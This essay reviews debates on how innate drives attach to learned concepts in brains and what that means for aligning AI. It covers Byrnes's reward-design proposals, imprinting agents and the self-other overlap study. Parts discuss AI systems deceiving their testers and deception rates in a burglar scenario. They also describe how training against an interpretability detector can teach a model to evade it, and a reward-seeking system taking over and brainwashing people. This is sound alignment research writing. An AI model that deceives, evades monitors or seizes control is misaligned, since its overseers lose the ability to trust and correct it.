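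Whether people pursue *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, is a separate question. Yudkowsky thinks contraception shows that they don't, and that this is the one known case of an outside process building a general intelligence and losing control of its aims. Pope replies that evolution had no chance of making people value genetic fitness, because no early human had the concept. None could therefore value it more than others did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) he adds that ancient and modern people are separately trained learners, not one learner that changed its behaviour in a new setting. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the usual story about contraception, in which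 evolution made people care about sex, and technology later cut the link between sex and children. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* calls human intelligence an enormous success by evolution's own measure. This dispute is about genes and species, so it can't settle how well a brain attaches innate drives to the right learned concepts.

### Targets that Byrnes thinks are within reach

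Byrnes begins *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* with a conditional version of the existence proof. If people can bring about a good future, then AI systems that resemble people closely enough probably can too. Otherwise, the future will go badly whatever anyone builds. Byrnes recognizes that much depends on "closely enough", and he calls finding code that would give a system good motives an unsolved problem. His argument therefore supports only the claim that such motives are possible.

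He is more specific about which goals a designer could give a "ruthless" optimiser, a system that pursues its goal without regard to anything else. He has ideas for how to give a brain-like system of this kind a goal that is a simple, almost indivisible concept, is concrete, can be checked immediately, or has to do with people's feelings. He doesn't know how to do it for a complicated goal described in words, such as whatever an idealised version of humanity would want if it knew more.

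The line might fall there because learned predictors need correct answers from innate circuits to train on. Those circuits can signal alarm or, in Byrnes's account of compassion, a person's own feelings. But no circuit could signal what an idealised humanity would have wanted, so a predictor of that would have nothing to train on. Byrnes's list consists of ideas, and he hasn't demonstrated any of this in a working system.

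A goal that we could feasibly give an AI system may still be a bad one. Suppose the system's goal is to please people with its answer in the short term, and they ask it for a plan to make AI safe. It will look for a plan that pleases them, whether or not the plan works. Byrnes thinks people are easy to please in this way, because experts on AI safety disagree, so some must have been convinced by plans that are wrong. If the goal is to please people in the long term, he expects something worse, because the surest method would be to take over the world and brainwash everyone.

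Byrnes is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about pointing a system's goals at a few particular concepts, but he agrees that succeeding could be disastrous. He concludes that the system also needs other motives, such as honesty and a sincere wish to help.

People also pursue goals much vaguer than anything on Pope's list. A reader of his essay pointed out that many people care about philosophy and about doing what is right, though professional philosophers still dispute what these are. This is further evidence that a learned concept can become a goal even when nobody can define it. The reader also asked how a developer could make sure an AI learned to value the right version of such a concept when there are many competing ones. The human example is little help here, because different people have ended up valuing different versions.

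### A target nobody set in advance

No one chose love of family as a goal and then built a brain to pursue it. We count it as a success because we are people and approve of what people happen to value. One critic compared this to a gun that has fired one bullet. You can expect it to fire another, but you shouldn't expect the second bullet to hit the first. A process similar to the one that gave people their values would presumably give an AI some values, but they needn't be ours.

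Turner replied that he and Pope want to understand how rewards produce values within one lifetime and then use the important part of that process, rather than run evolution again and hope for the best. He also doubts that a second attempt has to produce exactly the same values. He imagines a version of you who grew up with two innate rewards swapped, so that scuttling spiders appealed to them the way small furry animals appeal to you. He thinks the two of you would mostly get along, and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with rabbits and another with spiders.

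But Turner's two versions of you differ only in the two swapped rewards, so both have whatever makes you willing to compromise. A critic could accept the example and still expect a system with none of the human rewards to have no interest in the bargain.

Learning experiments better answer the objection that innate drives reach learned targets only in ways nobody controls, because in them researchers chose the targets in advance. Kendrick and colleagues chose which lambs would grow up with goats, and so determined which species the males would court. Other researchers chose whom participants would come to care about by pairing that person's happiness with rewards for the participants. Psychologists have often conditioned fear of a tone they chose.

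These targets were all simple, though, and the experimenter could put them in front of the learner. The results also leave some doubt about what the target was. A ram that courts goats may be attracted to goats, to animals with a certain kind of face, or to whatever looks like its mother. In a field, the same animals fit all three descriptions, so the experiment succeeds whichever one the ram learned. A developer would need to know which one a system had learned, because a powerful system might find a way to get one without the others.

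Developers can also state what they want, which evolution couldn't do. In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes imagines evolution as a character called Ev. A reader compared the instructions Ev gives people, such as basic desires for food and comfort, with what language models get. These models already understand people very well, and some training methods include a written specification of how the model should behave, so a developer can describe the target far better than Ev could. But a model could understand the specification perfectly without adopting it as a goal.

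### The generations of failures behind a working drive

The innate drives we see in living animals may attach to the right targets so reliably only because selection has removed the drives that didn't. Goslings with a drive that led them to follow foxes, for example, would have left no descendants. A developer who copied the general arrangement without the long process of selection might get something much less reliable.

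Turner mentions this difference in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Evolution had "a lot of tries" but no foresight, whereas AI developers can plan but will have very few tries with highly capable systems. They can't release many similar systems and keep those that turn out well. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky adds that some failures may not appear in weaker systems. Developers can't observe what a system would do with a real opportunity to overpower them until it has one, and by then it may be too late to correct anything.

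Pope's best reply is that evolution's attempts were extremely crude. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes per generation, after all that learning is over. It can't correct a child who learns the wrong lesson or choose the child's next experience. A developer can do both during training, and can also change the reward halfway through. One attempt by a developer may therefore be worth a great many of evolution's.

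That seems right for mistakes a developer can see. If the hospital's system starts to neglect patients whose charts look good, someone may notice and retrain it. Retraining doesn't help much with mistakes that show up only in new conditions, but evolution's many generations didn't help with those either. Selection could make the taste for sweetness work well in a world of fruit, but it did nothing to prepare that taste for sucralose. The number of tries affects whether a goal is the intended one, but evolution's many tries gave it no advantage over a developer in making a goal last in conditions that had never occurred before.

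### Kindness between equals

Perhaps people are kind largely because most of them can't get away with mistreating their neighbours, who can retaliate or tell others. Their treatment of farm animals suggests how they act when the other side is powerless. One critic of Turner and Pope's essay imagined someone who had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned that they could end any conflict by destroying their opponents. The critic didn't expect this person to care much about anyone else, and a defender of the essay agreed.

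The defenders, however, had counterexamples to the idea that kindness always depends on a balance of power. Parents have nearly complete power over a baby, and most of them use it for the baby's benefit. Many people love their pets, and some give up meat for the sake of animals that can never repay them. But babies and pets have features that set off innate caring responses, and natural selection strongly favored parents who cared for their babies. These examples therefore show that a drive can attach to someone much weaker, but not that it will do so without a circuit suited to the purpose.

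Byrnes went back and forth on this question for a long time, and his notes present both sides as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that Byrnes's own honesty depends on the possibility of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, and this comes to mind because getting caught is at least conceivable. A vastly more capable system could find lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. Similarly, a system that wanted admiration could alter people's brains to make them admire it more than any human brain now can.

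The optimist points out that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public when he is confident that he is right, though he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If he only feared disapproval, he would mind the disagreement more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and that this pride doesn't depend on how likely he is to be found out. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash it.

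The pessimist suspects that such pride needs occasional contact with real people who might object, since people often go wrong when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. The optimist offers the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed "pretty sane and humble". One leader can't settle the matter, especially since Byrnes concedes that Lee's power wasn't absolute, and many people would dispute that description. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system is set up the right way.

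*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* makes a similar prediction more confidently. Pope thinks someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to get rid of them if given enormous power over the future. He adds that the result would depend on the person, because many people would ruin themselves with reckless changes to their own minds.

The two sides also disagree about whether people's values would survive if they could change their own minds. A critic argued that people's values look stable only because people are limited, and that if they could rewrite themselves, little of what they now value would survive. Turner replied by imagining a shelf of pills that could give him any values he liked, and asked whether he would really choose one that made him want things he now finds worthless. If he understood what each pill did, he would choose according to his present values. This is a good reason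 to expect deliberate changes to preserve a goal, but it applies less to changes that nobody foresees, as when someone tries a drug without expecting it to become the most important thing in their life.

It is easier to study how people's goals change as they gain knowledge than as they gain power. We have plenty of evidence that some human goals survive a great deal of learning within the human range. Children learn where meat comes from, and adults lose their religion or study neuroscience, and most of them go on loving the same people. Other goals do change, as when someone reads about bees and begins to worry about them. Nobody has ever had the power that Yudkowsky and Byrnes are worried about, so both sides are extrapolating about how it would affect goals.

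### People who don't care

Psychopathy is the best-known exception to the rule that people come to care about one another. Psychopaths typically show little empathy or remorse. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults in the general population are psychopaths. The figure was 1.2 per cent in studies that used the PCL-R, a checklist that trained assessors complete from an interview and a person's records. Estimates depend heavily on the definition, because psychopathy is a matter of degree and any estimate requires a cut-off.

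Even the lower figure would be alarming as a failure rate for powerful AI. A society can cope with one dangerous person in 83 because the other 82 can restrain him. Copies of an AI system wouldn't provide the same protection. If training had a 1.2 per cent chance of producing a system that cared about nobody, and the developer ran a million copies of the result, there would be a 1.2 per cent chance that all million would care about nobody, rather than 12,000 bad copies that the good ones could restrain.

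But psychopathy may be the wrong failure to count. If some people with the condition have a weak or missing drive to care about others, their problem is the drive itself, not the concept it attached to. A developer would at least know whether they had included the drive. The more relevant failures would be people whose sympathy works normally but attaches to the wrong things, like someone who grieves for a broken toy and feels nothing for a neighbour. Psychopathy rates don't measure how common that is.

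People differ widely in how kind they are, and supporters of Turner and Pope find this encouraging. They argue that if the mechanisms behind kindness were already working as well as they could, people would all be about equally kind, so something must be adjustable. One supporter argued that, since picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about ten halvings of the group, someone who understood the causes of kindness might produce a much larger difference than such selection does.

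However, halving the group requires a way to tell who is kinder. Yudkowsky warns that an AI could behave well because it is deliberately deceiving the people who test it. A test based only on behaviour would favour both the kindest candidates and the best actors, and some people with psychopathy are known for their charm. The supporter's argument therefore works only if the developer can see what the system is trying to do, or knows which rewards lead to real concern for others and which lead to a good imitation of it.

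## Proposals to copy the arrangement in artificial agents

A child learns what dogs are during the same years as it learns to like or fear them, whereas a language model already has most of its concepts when its developers start training it with rewards.

This order makes some things easier, because the developers can look for a concept in the network before they decide what to reward.

But the model has also learned from human text how people flatter, lie and hold grudges. A reader of Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argued that learning to predict text gives a model many potential behaviours and that reward then selects among them. The selected behaviour only weakly implies any goal behind it. A language model also has no separate place for its motives, because reward changes the same connections that hold its concepts. Byrnes thinks the brain keeps motives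 and concepts apart.

Byrnes's own proposals are for a different kind of machine, a future "brain-like" agent. It would keep learning about the world while a reward function, a short piece of code its developers write, trained its values. Nobody has built such an agent with human-level abilities.

### Making feelings readable

For such an agent to find people's happiness rewarding, the reward function has to respond to the agent's concept of happiness, which starts out as one unlabelled pattern among many. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers three ways to make concepts of emotion readable.

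One proposal is to give the agent emotions of its own. It would learn concepts for its own states, and a predictor trained on those states would then respond when the agent recognised the same state in somebody else, as in his account of compassion. The agent's emotions would have to be similar enough to human ones for it to recognise them in people. An agent built without ugly emotions such as spite might not recognise them in others.

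Developers could also let the agent watch many videos of people. It would form concepts of emotions because they help to predict what people do next. The developers would then find those concepts in the trained network and label them. The agent wouldn't have to feel anything, but the developers would need reliable tools for *interpretability*, the study of what the patterns inside a network represent.

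The third way is to build the concepts by hand. Byrnes suspects this idea is "kinda incoherent". Listing emotions is easy, but it is hard to connect each one to everything relevant to it, such as a tone of voice, a slammed door or news that someone has failed an exam. He thinks an agent has to learn those connections. He makes the same objection to evolutionary psychologists who believe that genes build such concepts in people.

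All three would be easier with a detailed account of how human emotions work, which doesn't exist. Byrnes leans towards inspecting the network, though he isn't sure that an agent without human-like emotions could develop all the motives he wants it to have.

A labelled concept of suffering also has no effect while the agent is thinking about something else. Byrnes would therefore copy the social attention reflex, using ordinary software to detect faces and speech, and make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding. Videos might be enough to train sympathy reward, but approval reward would need live conversations because the people in a video aren't thinking about the agent. Developers could choose whose approval the agent finds rewarding.

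Even so, approval is a poor way to teach an agent honesty. Suppose the agent wants Hugh's approval. Hugh will be pleased whenever he approves, whether or not the agent has been honest, so the agent may learn to *seem* honest. Byrnes would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. He thinks his own pride in being honest and clear developed this way. His imaginary Bob took the same "desire-first" route from loving wine to being proud of his expertise.

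### Reading the network during training

Labelling a concept and then rewarding the agent according to what it represents means using interpretability inside training, which many safety researchers regard as a serious mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique", and Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Suppose developers find a pattern that is active when a language model is being deceptive, and they penalise the model whenever a detector picks it up. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the network represents deception so that the detector stops working. In the second case, the developers would have a deceptive model and no way of noticing.

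Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) accepts this argument completely for today's language models. But he thinks human brains do something similar. Believing that a distant friend is suffering is unpleasant in itself, so some innate circuit must be responding to a pattern in your world model.

He separates beliefs from desires to explain why this doesn't ruin the world model. In his simplified version, the belief part produces a thought, and the desire part scores it by adding up learned weights, much as the spider predictor did. Reward changes only those weights, and the belief part changes only when its predictions are wrong. When you learn that your friend is ill, the unpleasantness can change what you want to do, but it doesn't directly push your brain to store "my friend is ill" in a form that the innate circuit can't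 read. In a language model, the same training signal would affect both beliefs and desires.

A week later Byrnes added a correction saying that the separation blocks only the direct route. Suppose the agent can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. Reward won't create the second plan, but if the agent happens to try it and isn't detected, reward will make the agent more likely to use it again. A plan that only partly evades the detector might also earn slightly more reward, leading the agent step by step towards one that evades it fully.

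People have evasions of this kind too. Byrnes thinks autistic adults who have learned to avoid overwhelming social reactions may know that someone is angry with them without having the instant reaction other people have. A model of other people's feelings can stay accurate while its connection to motivation weakens. This is why Byrnes wasn't persuaded by a reader who thought the human version must be robust because an accurate model is so useful.

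Other readers asked whether the separation could be added to existing networks. One suggested *gradient routing*, which limits the parts of a network that a given training signal can change. Reward based on interpretability would then change only the parts responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that a language model may not have such parts, and that forcing it to have them might make it less capable. Another reader doubted that brains read anything as complicated as other people's mental states in this way. That objection applies to Byrnes's whole account of compassion, which nobody has tested.

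There is also a dispute about whether anyone should study this now. Opponents fear that AI companies will adopt the methods to make their models more capable and break their own safety checks in the process. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that companies would find it very difficult to rebuild their highly optimised training systems. That makes careless adoption less likely, but a large enough gain in performance would presumably be worth the effort. Some people in the industry are enthusiastic. Goodfire's *intentional design* says that developers train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and start again because they can't steer training while it is under way. Goodfire hopes that interpretability will let them do so.

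### When should the labels stop?

Byrnes says he has thought repeatedly about another problem, which he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", without resolving it. Suppose the hospital from the previous section gives its agent a predictor for "this patient is well" and trains the predictor with labels from nurses who have examined the patients.

If the labelling continues, the predictor will learn to predict whatever gets labelled. If the hospital then buys a drug that gives dying patients a healthy colour and a good appetite for a week, the nurses will give these patients the label too, and the agent will learn to value the drug.

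Suppose the hospital had instead stopped the training before the drug arrived. The predictor's connections are fixed, and the strongest comes from the concept "has no symptoms". The agent later learns from further medical study that tumours can grow for years without symptoms. It now knows that many symptom-free patients are seriously ill, but the predictor still responds to them as if they were well, and the old labels no longer mean what the nurses meant by them.

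Brains seem to run both risks, since the spider predictor copies its detector's mistakes and the goat-raised rams didn't correct theirs.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes gives a more worrying case of knowledge undermining a label. Developers would like an agent that gives people advice but never manipulates them. He thinks people draw that line partly through an intuition about free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the press seems to come from Bob's will and not from yours. But the better an agent can predict people, the less sense this distinction makes, because the agent can trace every decision to earlier causes, including things it said. An agent that had learned to avoid manipulation as people understand it might then no longer have a clear concept of what to avoid.

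Byrnes tentatively answers that the labels should mostly keep coming. On the related question of whether to lock in values such as the belief that torture is wrong, he also prefers to leave them open, mainly because people already live with values that can change. Locking them in would prevent moral progress and might produce something brittle, while leaving them open makes it hard to predict what the agent will want later. He hopes to postpone the worst changes by having the agent think about new technologies and discuss them with people before anyone builds them, though he concedes that philosophy alone can overturn a person's concepts. He also expects an agent that cares about something to try to keep caring about it.

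The human precedent is only partly reassuring, because people who go on learning from reward can become addicted.

### Machines that imprint

Experiments so far have copied much smaller parts of the brain's arrangement. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, put simulated birds in a virtual room. Each bird had a camera in its head and could move forwards or backwards, turn or stay still. One part of its network learned to predict what it would see next. Another part chose the bird's movements and received reward whenever the prediction was wrong, which made the bird curious. Moving carried a small penalty.

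The agents were not programmed to stay together. They spread out at first, but with training they began to seek each other out, because their companions were the least predictable things in an otherwise empty white room. This happened only if learning stopped after a certain period, as it does in Byrnes's sketch of the gosling, probably because a curious agent that kept learning would lose interest in companions it could predict.

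Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, compared similar agents with real chicks. The chicks had spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. The researchers trained 312 agents in a virtual copy of the chamber, using three versions of curiosity, then froze the agents' networks and tested them.

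| Test | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent near the familiar object and not a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

An agent with no preference would have spent 50 per cent of its time near the object. One version of curiosity produced an average of exactly 50 per cent, while the best version reached 67 per cent. The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did, though they had the same learning rules and surroundings.

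Even the 37 per cent may be too high, because the other screen in that test was blank and an agent drawn to any moving object would have passed. When the other screen showed an unfamiliar object, 21 per cent of the agents consistently preferred the unfamiliar one. Pak and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar object usually matched the original picture more closely, pixel by pixel, because it appeared from the original angle. But the agents had earned their reward from novelty, so some may have preferred the object because it was new.

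These agents had no innate detector for mothers and no drive to stay near one. The experiments show that a rough kind of imprinting can arise from curiosity alone, but that it is much less reliable than imprinting in chicks. An obvious next test would be to add a crude detector for faces or lifelike movement. If the agents then behaved more like chicks, that would be evidence that the detector helps with imprinting.

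### Blurring the line between self and other

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio, 2024) draws on research on empathy. Part of the brain is active both when people feel distress and when they see it in others. The activity in the two cases is more similar than usual in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, and less similar in people with psychopathic traits. The researchers asked whether a language model would be more honest if it were made to represent itself and others more similarly.

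The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who they were about. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran both prompts through the model and adjusted it to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets of activity at one layer.

In the main test, the model competes with a burglar called Bob for an expensive object. Only the model is told which room the object is in, and Bob asks it for the location. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. A second scenario changed the wording and replaced the burglary with a treasure hunt.

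| Model | Deceived Bob before | Deceived Bob after | Deceptive in treasure hunt before | Deceptive in treasure hunt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training reduced general ability only slightly, with the two larger models losing about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a ten-point benchmark. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 per cent of the time.

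The large reduction in deception may not mean that the model has become honest. Bob has the same goal as the model, so a model that answers as if Bob were itself will send him to the right room even if it has no regard for the truth. A better test would have Bob ask for the cheap object. An honest model would direct him to it, while a model that confused Bob with itself might send him to the expensive one.

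It's also unclear whether overlap caused the change. Gemma became far less deceptive, but the researchers' first measure of overlap, taken across one type of layer, didn't change. They found an increase only when they measured another type. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and that they hadn't tried the method on models trained to hide their intentions.

They also trained small simulated agents to lead a rival into a trap, and found that these agents had less overlap than honest ones. With at least 500 rounds of data, the measure distinguished the two every time. They suggest that low overlap could be a sign of deception that is hard to fake. But their method trains models to increase overlap, the practice that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz warn against. After that training, high overlap would no longer be good evidence that a model was honest.

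On Byrnes's account of compassion, overlap wouldn't be enough to make an agent kind, because the same overlap can lead to cruelty towards an enemy.

None of these experiments tests the whole arrangement. A full test would need an innate detector that supplies correct answers, a predictor that learns from them while the agent's concepts are still forming, and a reward that depends on the prediction. The imprinting agents had no detector, and the language models had neither a detector nor a reward for caring about Bob.

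### The case for studying reward and mapping brains

Byrnes thinks reward functions get far too little attention for the influence they have. A program rewarded for winning at the board game Othello becomes an expert at winning, but with one sign changed in the code, it becomes an expert at losing instead. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to get more reward. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study the cortex and the striatum and mostly ignore the hypothalamus.

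One of his examples shows why the subject is hard. A reward function can respond only to lies that something detects, so punishing an agent for lying is the same rule as punishing it for getting caught, even though only the first sounds sensible. Reading the agent's thoughts is attractive because it might catch lies that would otherwise go undetected. He would also count it as progress if the research proved that no reward function can make an agent care about people.

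Marblestone wants to look for answers in a *connectome*, a map of every connection in a brain. He told Patel that it could show how many kinds of steering signal there are and which learned predictors each one trains. He would map a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. By his account, a recent report put the cost of the first mouse connectome at several billion dollars, and a group called E11 Bio is trying to cut that to the low tens of millions. He thinks the whole programme would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. Marblestone has a stake in the argument because E11 Bio is a Convergent Research project.

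Patel objected that researchers can already see every connection in an artificial network and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that he doesn't need to know how a brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge, only how it is wired to learn and what trains it. This is a good answer for the steering subsystem, where genes are thought to specify the wiring. But a wiring map doesn't record how strong each connection is or what a circuit does, so researchers would still need experiments like those on hunger neurons.

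The work might also come too late. Marblestone guessed in December 2025 that transformative AI was about ten years away, and said that a connectome wouldn't matter much if such AI arrived within two or three years. He also thinks, following Byrnes, that an agent needs far fewer innate drives to be intelligent than to be decent. If so, developers could build a very capable agent without solving the problem the maps are meant to help with.

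### Copying the faults as well

Byrnes doesn't want to copy human drives wholesale, because they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking. He would fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", so that the agent never enjoyed anyone's suffering. He thinks the agent would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims should be reason enough.

The kinder drives can go wrong too. A powerful agent with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this by making the agent respect what people want and take pride in following their norms. Byrnes worries that sympathy would slowly weaken this second motive. Without ever breaking a norm, the agent might gradually shift the norms until everyone accepted being drugged. He hopes that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it. He also reasons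 that there must be some strength of sympathy between having no effect and overriding everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.

These drives evolved in people who grew up in human bodies, at human speed, among others who could punish them. As the previous section describes, Byrnes debated with himself whether decency survives without the threat of punishment. An agent that thinks much faster than anyone around it would be an extreme case of this problem.

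His favourite plan is to build a "disagreeable nerd", an agent that wants to work out the truth about the risks from AI and tell people, even when they don't want to hear it. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the other plans look worse. He admits that someone who understood algorithms but not people would never try to make a machine honest by labelling its concepts of human feelings, making it enjoy resolving confusion, and hoping that the two would combine into pride. Part of him finds it terrifying to rely on something so convoluted. But he also sees some reason for optimism, because if studying people can turn up one idea that no engineer would have had, there may be simpler ones still to find.
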